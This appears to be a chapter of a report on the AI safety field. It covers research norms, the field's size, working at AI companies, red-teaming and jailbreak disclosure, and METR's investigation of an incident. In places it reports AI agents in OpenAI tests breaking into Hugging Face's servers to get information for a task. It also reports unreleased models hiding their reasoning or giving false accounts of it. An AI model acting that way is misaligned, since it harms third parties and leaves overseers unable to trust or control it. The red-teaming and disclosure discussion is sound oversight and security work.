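Close ties can also narrow what people study. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behavior from its internal parts. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for this work "misguided" and attributed it to the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and certain grantmakers. Academics who study language have complained that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. Other researchers have compared work on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims,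 with the ape language experiments of the 1970s, which were run by people who badly wanted the apes to talk. These critics want stricter evidence because they take the danger seriously.

*Whose Safety?* repeats an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that AI safety's ideas descend partly from eugenics. The origin of a field's ideas has little bearing on whether a particular test of a model is sound. The paper's complaint about who makes decisions is stronger, because AI companies write their own published safety rules, and the people their models affect have had no part in writing them. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that the field has since broadened in response to its critics, for example by taking up technical work on governance.

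Defenders answer that speed matters more in AI safety than in most sciences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research group, found it much easier to take on people he already knew than to vet strangers. Peer review in machine learning is also in poor shape. Reviewers are unpaid, and so many had begun using ChatGPT to do the job that a major conference condemned the practice.

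These are good reasons to post a paper online before review, as most machine-learning researchers already do, but weaker reasons never to submit it. In 2023 Krueger listed the explanations that safety researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing in the usual places: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, and were too busy. Trust between friends speeds up the work, but a regulator or a skeptical professor does not share that trust and has to judge by the evidence.

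In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) tried to measure how often anyone checks that evidence. In his pilot sample of ten papers, nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite one could be as high as 28 percent. The measure also misses replications done after a paper comes out. Navaie did all the coding himself and included no papers from other parts of AI for comparison. A larger study, with a second person checking the coding, is under way. The pilot suggests that outside checks are uncommon in AI safety, but it cannot show that they are rarer there than elsewhere in AI.

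### How large the field is

By one person's count, about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022, 300 in technical research and 100 in policy and similar subjects. The same person counted about 1,100 in 2025, with 600 in technical work and 500 in the rest. By these counts, the field grew about 40 percent a year from a small base. Cybersecurity had about 5,000 people for every one in AI safety.

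The 2025 total is rough. Its compiler used an AI search tool to help find organizations, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. The count omits most researchers at ordinary university departments and many Chinese groups. It lists ten technical staff at Russell's Berkeley center, but a member of the center said there were about 18. Someone at a Cambridge institute thought only about a quarter of the 25 people credited to it should have been counted. The count also lists just 85 technical safety workers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic combined, a figure that depends heavily on how one separates safety work from product improvement.

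Another project used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. Based on titles and abstracts, the model classed 2,328 of them as AI safety. A separate search of the full texts looked for links to a list of known safety organizations, training programs and funders.

| | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 2,701 | 11,979 |
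| Safety papers | 9 | 999 |
| Safety's share | 0.3% | 8.3% |
| Safety papers with searchable text | 9 | 954 |
| Linked to a listed organization or funder | 5 (56%) | 150 (16%) |

The 2026 column leaves out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. Safety's share rose most in 2024, from 1.5 to 4.2 percent.

Papers with a link to the established community increased thirtyfold, from 5 to 150, while papers without one increased about two hundredfold, from 4 to 804. Linked papers therefore fell from more than half of the literature to about 16%.

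The 16 percent is a lower bound. The search covered only the listed organizations, and only the first-page affiliations and the beginning of the acknowledgments, so it could miss a mentor thanked in an appendix. It also lacked the text of 45 papers. If all 45 had a link, the share would rise to just under 20 percent. For the true share to be even half of the 954 papers, the search would have to have missed links in 327 papers while finding them in 150. That seems unlikely, so the decline is probably real. Its size is less certain, because reclassifying one paper from 2019 would change that year's share by 11 points.

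These figures weaken the charge of insularity in one respect. Hundreds of safety papers a year now pass conventional peer review, and most of their authors have no visible tie to the old community. Some may not consider themselves part of AI safety. For instance, someone who has long studied how to fool image classifiers may write a paper that the model labels as safety research.

Influence over AI safety research has spread less widely than authorship. Across all years in the dataset, Coefficient Giving appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, while the next most frequently named philanthropic funder appears in 10. Google DeepMind has at least one author on 107 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. These counts omit forum posts and the companies' own reports, where much of the work still appears.

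Any count of AI safety researchers depends on how the field is defined. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that it should cover every harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy, rather than mainly catastrophes from future systems. The conference dataset classifies fairness work separately, so their definition would make the field larger and the old community's share of it even smaller. *Mind the Gap!*, which maps connections among more than 6,000 papers, found that safety and ethics researchers have mostly collaborated within their own group.

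### Whether to work at an AI company

The best-paid work on preventing an AI catastrophe is often at the companies building advanced AI. Many people in the field therefore have to decide whether to work for a company whose technology they think could be catastrophic. The nonprofit career service 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism, has tried to answer this question since 2023.

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours, 2023) answers that "it's complicated". A safety researcher at one of these companies may get stronger models, more computing power and better colleagues, and may influence what the company does. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied further development to safety measures, and OpenAI and DeepMind adopted similar ones within about a year. The main argument against working there is that most jobs at these companies speed up the arrival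 of dangerous systems, leaving less time to prepare. 80,000 Hours advises against work that mainly speeds up AI development, though it allows exceptions.

That rule is hard to apply to safety research itself. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, to make models do what people want. It also made chatbots far more useful, which attracted customers and investment. 80,000 Hours still guesses that much research of this kind reduces risk overall, but admits that people in the field disagree about which research does.

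The advice rejects the common excuse that somebody else would take the job anyway. A company presumably hires the person it expects to do the work best, so if the work is harmful, a better employee does more harm. The advice also warns that colleagues and high pay can change what someone believes, or make it hard to leave. When 80000_Hours and Koehler (2024) reposted it, they explained that events over the previous year had made them more worried about these jobs. Until May 2024, for example, OpenAI had used financial pressure to make departing employees promise not to criticize the company or reveal the promise.

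The companies also control what their researchers publish. Transformer reports that OpenAI and DeepMind tightened their rules from about 2022, as they began to sell products. An anonymous former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts. He said most of their comments were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right. Researchers learned to avoid projects they didn't expect to be approved. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about AI's benefits faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its dangers.

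This evidence comes from a few people who have left one company. Employers also have ordinary reasons to check what staff publish, since a paper can reveal trade secrets or help someone misuse a model. But readers who see only the approved papers can't tell what the review removed. Consultants at @stake signed confidentiality agreements about Microsoft's software, yet hackers elsewhere could buy Windows and look for the same flaws. Outsiders can't buy an unreleased AI model, so if the company doesn't publish a result about it, others may have no way to obtain that result.

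Critics accuse AI companies of safety-washing, or using safety research to make a dangerous business look responsible. The publication Transformer contrasts these companies with the tobacco industry, which denied that its product was harmful. AI executives warn of disaster, then say they must build the technology before someone less careful does. A cynical company might say the same things as a sincere one, so sacrifices made for safety are better evidence of sincerity than public statements.

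The dispute became public in November 2026, just before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. On November 18 the Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, along with scientists, lawyers and technology executives. The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet "races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees even though it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) reports that the organizers pointed to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause on its own if necessary.

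The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), published in the center's own newsletter. Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion on November 19, in the largest public offering ever. But Nolan (2026) wrote in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company was losing allies who had helped to build it.

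The signers agree on little besides Anthropic's image. They include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI; Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development and is known online as Beff Jezos; and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded the rival company xAI. The statement acknowledges that Anthropic's competitors are in the same race, but it singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as the safe one. That is fair if the image attracts recruits who would otherwise have stayed away. The statement doesn't say whether the safety researchers already at Anthropic would do more good by leaving.

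*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) appeared six days later. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies told Axios, a news site, that many employees no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be made safe enough for the public. The models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some hid their reasoning or gave false accounts of it. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits first.

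OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company "doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down even when this was costly. Two dozen sources are too few to show how common these fears are among thousands of employees, but their accounts support both sides of the argument about jobs. Employees had seen things that outsiders could not, as 80,000 Hours had said they would, but the public learned of their fears through anonymous conversations with a reporter because the companies had not published them.

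Anthropic's spokesperson also told Mills that the company had delayed the main training of a recent model to allow for more security. Because a delay hurts a company that is racing competitors, this is some evidence against the charge of safety-washing. But outsiders cannot tell from the statement how much influence safety staff had on the decision.

### Safety staff at other companies

Some people with a background in security think the argument focuses too much on AI companies. Banks, hospitals and shops employ security specialists, as software makers do, often one or slightly more for every hundred employees. They think every organization that uses AI should similarly have staff who understand how it fails.

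The case rests on the fact that a developer cannot know the details of how each customer will use its model. Suppose a bank gives an AI agent access to its customer records. Someone has to decide whether the agent may change those records or only read them, whose accounts it may open, and who will watch for odd behavior. The company that trained the model doesn't know any of this. American regulators applied similar reasoning in 2011, after the financial crisis, when they told banks to test the mathematical models they relied on, even those bought from a supplier, and to have people who had not built a model challenge it.

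The proposal works less well for the dangers that worried Yudkowsky. A bank's staff cannot look inside a model they rent, and they can do nothing about one that escapes control before its developer releases it. But a failure at an AI company can cause an emergency at another organization. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test in July attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Security professionals are the obvious people to recruit. If one in a thousand of the world's 5.5 million learned to do this work, that group would be five times the size of the AI safety field in the 2025 count. Courses such as AI Security Bootcamp try to attract them, and organizers have suggested reaching them through security conferences and blogs instead of waiting for them to find LessWrong.

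Recruiters have found that safety researchers and security staff mean different things by "AI security". Safety researchers mostly mean protecting people from very capable AI, while security staff usually mean protecting an employer from data leaks, fines and embarrassment. Many security staff also distrust anything with AI in its name after a decade of exaggerated sales pitches. A former official of Australia's cyber agency who started an AI security company found that few clients would pay to hear about long-term dangers, though they would pay for help with privacy and regulation. She now markets a course on privacy and regulation and includes the paperclip machine thought experiment in the lessons. She says many students finish the course alarmed, but her account needs some caution because she sells it.

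By 2001, @stake had found that its customers paid for risk management and had little interest in research. Regulation may well lead thousands of ordinary companies to hire AI safety staff in order to comply. Those companies will then decide which risks their staff work on.

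## Red-teaming AI models and reporting their flaws

AI companies took bug bounties, disclosure policies and the term "red-teaming" from computer security. A security red team imitates an attacker to help defenders find their weak points. For AI, red-teaming usually means trying to make a model behave harmfully or reveal dangerous abilities. A jailbreak is a method of getting past a model's safeguards.

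### What changes when the target is a model

| | Penetration test | AI red-team exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Named computers, buildings or accounts | A model's behavior, sometimes with the software around it |
| Success | Access that the owner meant to prevent | An answer or action that the company forbids |
| Repeatability | The same steps usually work again | The same words may work once and then fail |
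| Repair | A patch removes the flaw | Retraining or filtering makes the behavior rarer |

A penetration tester who gets into a locked account has clearly succeeded, but somebody has to judge an AI red-teamer's result, because one expert may consider a model's answer dangerous while another considers it no more harmful than information in a library book.

Models are also partly random. Suppose a request gets a forbidden answer 5 percent of the time, and each attempt is independent. A tester who tries it 20 times has a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. If the company then retrains the model and 20 more attempts produce no failures, that proves little, because an unchanged model would give the same result 36 percent of the time. Even if retraining did cut the rate to 1 percent, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

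A software patch changes the faulty lines of code, but retraining an AI model adjusts numbers that affect everything it does, so fixing one flaw may change other behavior. Companies therefore add defenses around the model. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic can tighten a classifier without retraining the model, but a tighter classifier also blocks more legitimate requests. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2024), which draws on tests at Microsoft, concludes that AI safety and security "will never be 'solved'".

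Ordinary security has flaws like this too. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of BGP, the insecure protocol that Mudge discussed before the Senate. Engineers can't replace it because too many networks depend on it, so they block particular attacks and try to limit the damage from the rest.

### One kind of red team or two

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming is a specialized form of traditional red-teaming and should adopt its methods. They compared 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on traditional red-teaming. None of the AI papers described agreeing on terms with the system's owner beforehand or scanning the surrounding system, and none of the traditional papers described attacking an AI component. Real attackers don't limit themselves to one kind of target. A thief who wants a bank's customer records may find it easier to steal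 an employee's password than to trick the bank's chatbot.

The counts cover published research, which may differ from what companies' own teams do. Still, the advice seems right for AI products that run inside ordinary software. A written agreement on scope, permission and publication would also prevent some disputes between AI companies and outside testers.

The comparison with traditional security works less well when the danger comes from the model itself. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues wrote that models pursuing aims their developers did not intend seemed to pose "very little risk". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a year later. Unlike a web server undergoing a penetration test, a model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

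Three of the same researchers had earlier helped write a more skeptical paper, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), which asked whether red-teaming was a "silver bullet or security theater", meaning a display that reassures people without protecting them much. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws". The definition didn't specify which flaws testers should look for or how to tell whether they had looked hard enough. Feffer and colleagues accepted that red-teaming could be useful, but objected to presenting it as an answer to every risk.

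A penetration test that finds nothing also proves little, but the tester at least knows which machines to attack. Sven Cattell leads the AI Village, which runs AI events at DEF CON. In a 2024 talk, he complained that some self-described AI red-teamers were doing "brand safety work", according to a summary in the newsletter tl;dr sec. They were making chatbots less likely to say embarrassing things, which is useful to a company but does little to stop an attacker.

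### The DEF CON test of 2023

The best-known public test took place at DEF CON in August 2023, with White House support. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) called it the first public assessment of its kind. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied the models, and Scale AI built the testing platform, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

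Each participant had 50 minutes to attempt 21 challenges on subjects from misinformation to computer security. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that the winners received an expensive graphics card. The organizers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* counts 2,244 participants, including 220 students from 18 states. Participants held 17,469 conversations with the models, or nearly eight each, averaging 9.4 messages per conversation.

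Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) reports that participants got a model to break its rules or reveal information it should have protected in 2,702 conversations, or 15.5 percent of the total. This shows that amateurs with less than an hour could often get past the safeguards of the time. Because the participants were trying to make the models fail, the figure does not measure how often they failed in ordinary conversations. It also combines eight models and challenges of varying difficulty.

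Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that helped organize the test, published a report of the findings in April 2024. Some of its authors worked for Cohere and Google, whose models were among those tested, and the organizers let their corporate and government partners review it in advance. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* quotes the authors' statement that they worked independently. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Humane Intelligence, told ITPro Today that public tests were worth holding alongside companies' own because they brought in a wider range of people than a professional red team.

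Other organizers were less satisfied. They wrote in AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* that single examples could show testers where to look but were not a proper evaluation. A company could dismiss any one bad answer as a fluke. At the next year's test, in 2024, participants therefore had to submit a set of examples showing that a model tended to fail in a certain way. The developer accepted or rejected each report, and independent experts helped settle disputes. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the new attention to process a step in the right direction.

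Nearly 500 people took part, and even newcomers found flaws. But Cattell concluded afterward that public red-teaming of a model "is not possible", because companies' documents did not say clearly enough what their models were supposed to do. Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'* quotes this from a report on the conference. Without a written standard, a company can always say its model behaved as intended. There was a similar dispute over whether pwdump exposed a flaw in Windows NT.

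Cattell was probably too strict, since nobody needs a document to see that a chatbot should not explain how to build a chemical weapon. His point applies better to less obvious failures, such as flattery or bad medical advice. The DEF CON organizers wanted something like the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, a public catalog that numbers known software flaws, according to Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025). In *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security*, an organizer of the first two tests wrote that the focus on red-teaming was "missing the forest for the trees", because trust in software comes from years of reporting and fixing flaws.

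### Public testing in 2026

Much public testing now happens through company programs that run for months. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems that do not count as ordinary vulnerabilities, such as an outsider taking control of a user's AI agent. Such an attack must work at least half the time to qualify.

That rule makes reports easier to check, but it excludes a lot. An attack that worked 10 percent of the time would not qualify, yet a criminal who tried it on 1,000 people's agents could expect to take over about 100 of them.

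The public bounty also excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI handles some of those privately, and in 2026 it made a temporary bounty for biological risks permanent, though people must apply to join. OpenAI pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. According to Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, OpenAI announced a security testing drive with outside researchers in November and raised its top bug bounty to nearly $172,000, more than three times the maximum for a universal jailbreak.

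### Terms of service and account bans

Someone who tests a model without an invitation may be breaking the company's rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies. Their terms of service generally forbade users to seek the outputs a safety researcher would need to study, and a company could close a researcher's account or sue.

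The researchers knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. The artist Reid Southen, who co-wrote the paper, had tested whether Midjourney's image generator copied films and other artists' work. The company suspended him repeatedly, and he lost hundreds of dollars in fees. Midjourney warned in its terms that if anyone's copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

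Several companies already had safe harbors, but these mostly covered conventional security research. They protected a researcher who looked for a way into other users' accounts, but not one who looked for a way to make the model produce hate speech. Meta and Anthropic also kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

Longpre and colleagues drew partly on informal discussions with people who did this research, and acknowledged that they had missed people the rules had deterred entirely. They did not show that lawsuits were common. Losing an account was the more likely penalty, and it could be serious because a researcher might need that account for all her other work.

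The companies also had difficulty telling researchers from malicious users, because a researcher testing whether a model will help with a weapon types much the same words as someone who wants the weapon. Penetration testers solve this problem by signing a contract with the client, but a stranger testing a chatbot through an ordinary subscription has no such agreement.

### The proposed remedies

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. One, a legal safe harbor, would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed rules like those in computer security, such as avoiding harm to users, reporting flaws promptly and usually keeping the details private for 90 days. The company would not have the final say on whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

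The technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for their conduct. Alternatively, a company could offer an open appeals process and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. Advance approval would mean more work for the universities or nonprofits, but under an appeals process, a suspended researcher would have no access until someone heard the appeal.

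Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a later plan by Longpre and a larger group for a standard report form and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass reports to every company affected. Models trained in similar ways often share flaws, so a researcher who tells only one company may leave users of other companies' models exposed. For example, Sinha and colleagues write that OpenAI fixed a flaw that let people extract training data from a model, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

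Longpre called the existing ways of reporting AI flaws "a little bit of the Wild West" in a report on MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. People either emailed a company and often heard nothing more, or posted their jailbreaks on social media.

The group released a working version of the form, FLARE-AI, in July 2026. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that they collected different information and did not pass reports to one another. Reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more. FLARE-AI has six required questions and sends the answers to several recipients at once. But it is still a demonstration, and only a few organizations have agreed to receive reports from it. With government funding, CERT had far more authority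 within a few years of its founding.

### What companies have adopted

OpenAI extended its safe harbor to some model safety research in 2024, after seeing an early draft of the proposal. In January 2026, HackerOne offered its clients a standard promise for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees not to sue, to waive some of its terms of service and to support researchers if someone else sues them over authorized work. HackerOne's chief lawyer pointed out in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the Justice Department's 2022 policy does not clearly cover research on harmful outputs. The promise fills this gap, but it is voluntary and covers only the systems of companies that adopt it.

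Ten state bills on advanced AI put duties on developers, but none includes a safe harbor for security researchers who use AI, according to Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026).

Reporting has improved less than the legal terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that by August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a specific way to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies required researchers to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks the company had already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programs they had. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence that its model would give step-by-step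 guidance on a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several companies, so both have an interest in better access. But they quote the companies' own rules, which anyone can check. Their objection to the agreements also seems fair. Nobody should publish instructions for making a weapon, but a ban on mentioning a jailbreak that has already been fixed mainly protects the company's reputation.

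Anthropic was more open about cybersecurity than about biological weapons. In June 2026 the US government cut off access to its model Claude Fable 5 days after launch, reportedly because of a jailbreak. The government had lifted its export controls by early July, when Anthropic announced a new reporting program, according to Quartz (2026). Anyone may submit a cybersecurity jailbreak without signing an agreement, and may publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. They may also warn other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for the reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think government pressure explains why Anthropic was more open about cybersecurity. That is plausible, though details of a biological weapon are also harder to publish safely.

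Anthropic and several partners have drafted a five-level scale for rating these jailbreaks. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell, a software flaw, before anyone else knew about it in 2021, the jailbreak would have scored highly. It would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. A shared scale would make reports easier to compare, but companies still grade the flaws in their own models, and the Fable 5 shutdown has given them more reason to choose a low grade.

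### The argument from history

Longpre told Stanford HAI that software companies once did not want to hear about security bugs either, but "sunlight is the best disinfectant". In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) argue that security improved after outsiders could examine systems, report flaws and publish what they learned, despite companies' threats. They expect openness to help with AI too, where companies now restrict researchers in similar ways.

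They accept that hiding how a system works can make an attack harder, but say a company that relies on secrecy may leave its flaws unfixed. They also recommend that AI developers say exactly which failures their safeguards are not meant to prevent, as security engineers do. This would address much of Cattell's complaint about missing documentation.

The history supports part of their case. Publishing flaws did make vendors patch faster, though vendors also faced other pressures. But faster patching helps only if the flaw can be patched.

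Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe based their objection on that condition in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They asked whether publishing AI research would help people who want to misuse it more than people who want to prevent the misuse. The answer depends on what attackers would have learned anyway, whether they can use the research, and whether defenders can find a good remedy and get everyone to adopt it. Defenders can often do both for software, because a vendor can write a patch and distribute it. But if an AI system produces convincing lies, the weakness is in the people who believe them, and a software patch can't fix that.

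OpenAI had faced this question in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it released only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Releasing the model in stages gave OpenAI and its partners time to study misuse and build tools to detect the model's writing.

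Critics thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to attract publicity, or keeping researchers from checking its work. In August two graduates of Brown University released their own version of the full model, which they estimated cost about $50,000 in computing. Others could therefore get a comparable model roughly six months into OpenAI's nine-month delay. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its detector caught about 95 percent of the model's text, but OpenAI did not consider that enough to rely on the detector alone.

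The absence of misuse fits both sides' accounts, since the delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. The case does show that a delay is less effective when others can build the same thing, and that waiting does not necessarily produce a remedy. A software vendor can usually write a patch in 90 days, but after nine months OpenAI had a detector that still missed one text in twenty.

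Shevlane and Dafoe's objection is strongest for models whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer can't retrain or recall the copies. A model that runs only on the company's computers is easier to protect than Windows in one way, because a new classifier covers every user at once and no customer has to install anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google has argued that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and has relied on feedback buttons in its products instead. Even if Google is right, that is a reason to keep some details of a report private for longer, not to refuse the report.

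Hall and colleagues recognize some of these limits. They mention that biosecurity researchers are more cautious about publishing because the weaknesses they find are hard to fix, and they concede that older debates about encryption offer only limited guidance on AI misuse. Their arguments strongly support letting outsiders test models and report what they find, but give much less support to publishing every jailbreak and even less to releasing a dangerous model's parameters.

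Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026 that makes a similar distinction. Transluce normally tells developers first about flaws that attackers could exploit and that have a feasible fix, then publishes within 60 days. It decides case by case how to disclose behavior such as flattery or manipulation, which may have no quick fix. Publishing may be better in those cases because it helps people pick a safer product and does little to help attackers. Transluce may withhold dangerous details altogether, especially about downloadable models that nobody can repair.

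### Credentials for AI red-teamers

The training company Learn Prompting, for example, sells a certificate exam in AI red-teaming called AIRTP+. But no AI company seems to require such a certificate, and nothing yet creates demand for them as the payment card rules did for penetration testing. OpenAI chooses its outside red-teamers through applications, according to CyberScoop, and some work as little as five to ten hours a year. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped them get access.

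Formal credentials may become more important as companies restrict what their models will do. Anthropic said it expected Fable 5 to refuse help with penetration tests and bug bounties until it could limit such work to "known good actors". Someone will have to decide who qualifies. A certificate or an employer's letter would be easy to check, but it would favor people already in the industry over outsiders like L0pht's members, who tested software at night under false names.

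The first standard with some backing, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, applies to organizations. It sets minimum conditions for independent evaluators and requires them to publish a disclosure policy, much as CREST sets rules for testing companies. Transluce wrote its policy to meet that requirement, but the policy allows an exception when Transluce has signed a confidentiality agreement in return for special access to a model. Outside evaluators often need such access for their most important work.

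## METR, OpenAI and the dismissal of three safety researchers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and studies whether their developers could lose control of them. It is AI's closest counterpart to the independent security consultancy that @stake set out to be. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI brought METR in to investigate a serious failure. That autumn, OpenAI fired the employee who had been METR's technical contact and two of his colleagues.

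### Where METR came from and who pays for it

METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, and became a separate organization in late 2023. Beth Barnes, who led the project, had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, according to Giving What We Can, a group that advises donors. Several other METR researchers came from AI companies, Transformer reports, and METR hired others from funders and career services linked to effective altruism. Few people outside AI companies had experience with the most advanced models, but hiring from them meant that some staff would be evaluating their former colleagues' work.

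@stake earned its income from clients, including software vendors, whereas METR relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, which pools money from several donors. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes how it would divide the work with the research institute RAND. RAND would mainly study how people might misuse AI, and METR would study what models could do as autonomous agents. Later supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street and the British government's AI Security Institute. The European Union's AI Office also pays METR a small amount for technical advice.

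AI companies do give METR free use of their models, which would otherwise be a large expense. Barnes listed this among METR's conflicting incentives. At the time, METR would also take donations from AI company employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it can no longer accept any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. That probably costs METR a lot of money, since these companies employ many people who are both rich and worried about AI.

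### What METR may see and publish

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their internal models for its first *Frontier Risk Report* and read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They also showed METR unpublished evidence about whether their AI agents might cause harm inside the company. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each could then approve which of its unpublished evidence became public.

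OpenAI also reviews METR's reports on its models before publication. METR (2025) gives an example from its review of OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. METR had recommended that OpenAI state clear criteria for its danger thresholds, and it explained OpenAI's response by referring to differences between a draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. OpenAI considers such drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. METR did so and told readers about the edit. It said its conclusions had not changed, but readers lost some of the evidence for them.

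METR's own staff also work under strict rules. METR (2026) describes giving each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when both people in a conversation know whose model it is. Staff may not comment on an AI company using non-public information, so a researcher who sees something alarming in confidence can't hint at it in an interview. Staff may make specific criticisms based on public information, but the policy asks them to leave sweeping statements about companies to METR's official communications.

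The writer SE Gyges thinks METR is too weak and too close to the AI companies to restrain them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people he was auditing would normally have to withdraw. Gyges adds that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

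He is right about the access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from inside, but unlike a bank, an AI company can remove them. The objection about ties is weaker, because METR discloses them and publishes much of its work, so outsiders can at least check its reasoning. METR is also small. Its website lists 27 technical staff apart from its leaders, and by October it had placed six people at Anthropic alone.

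### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers to get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the incident that month and brought in METR to investigate.

In late August METR published a report on how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. @stake's confidentiality agreements would have prevented it from publishing a report like this on Microsoft.

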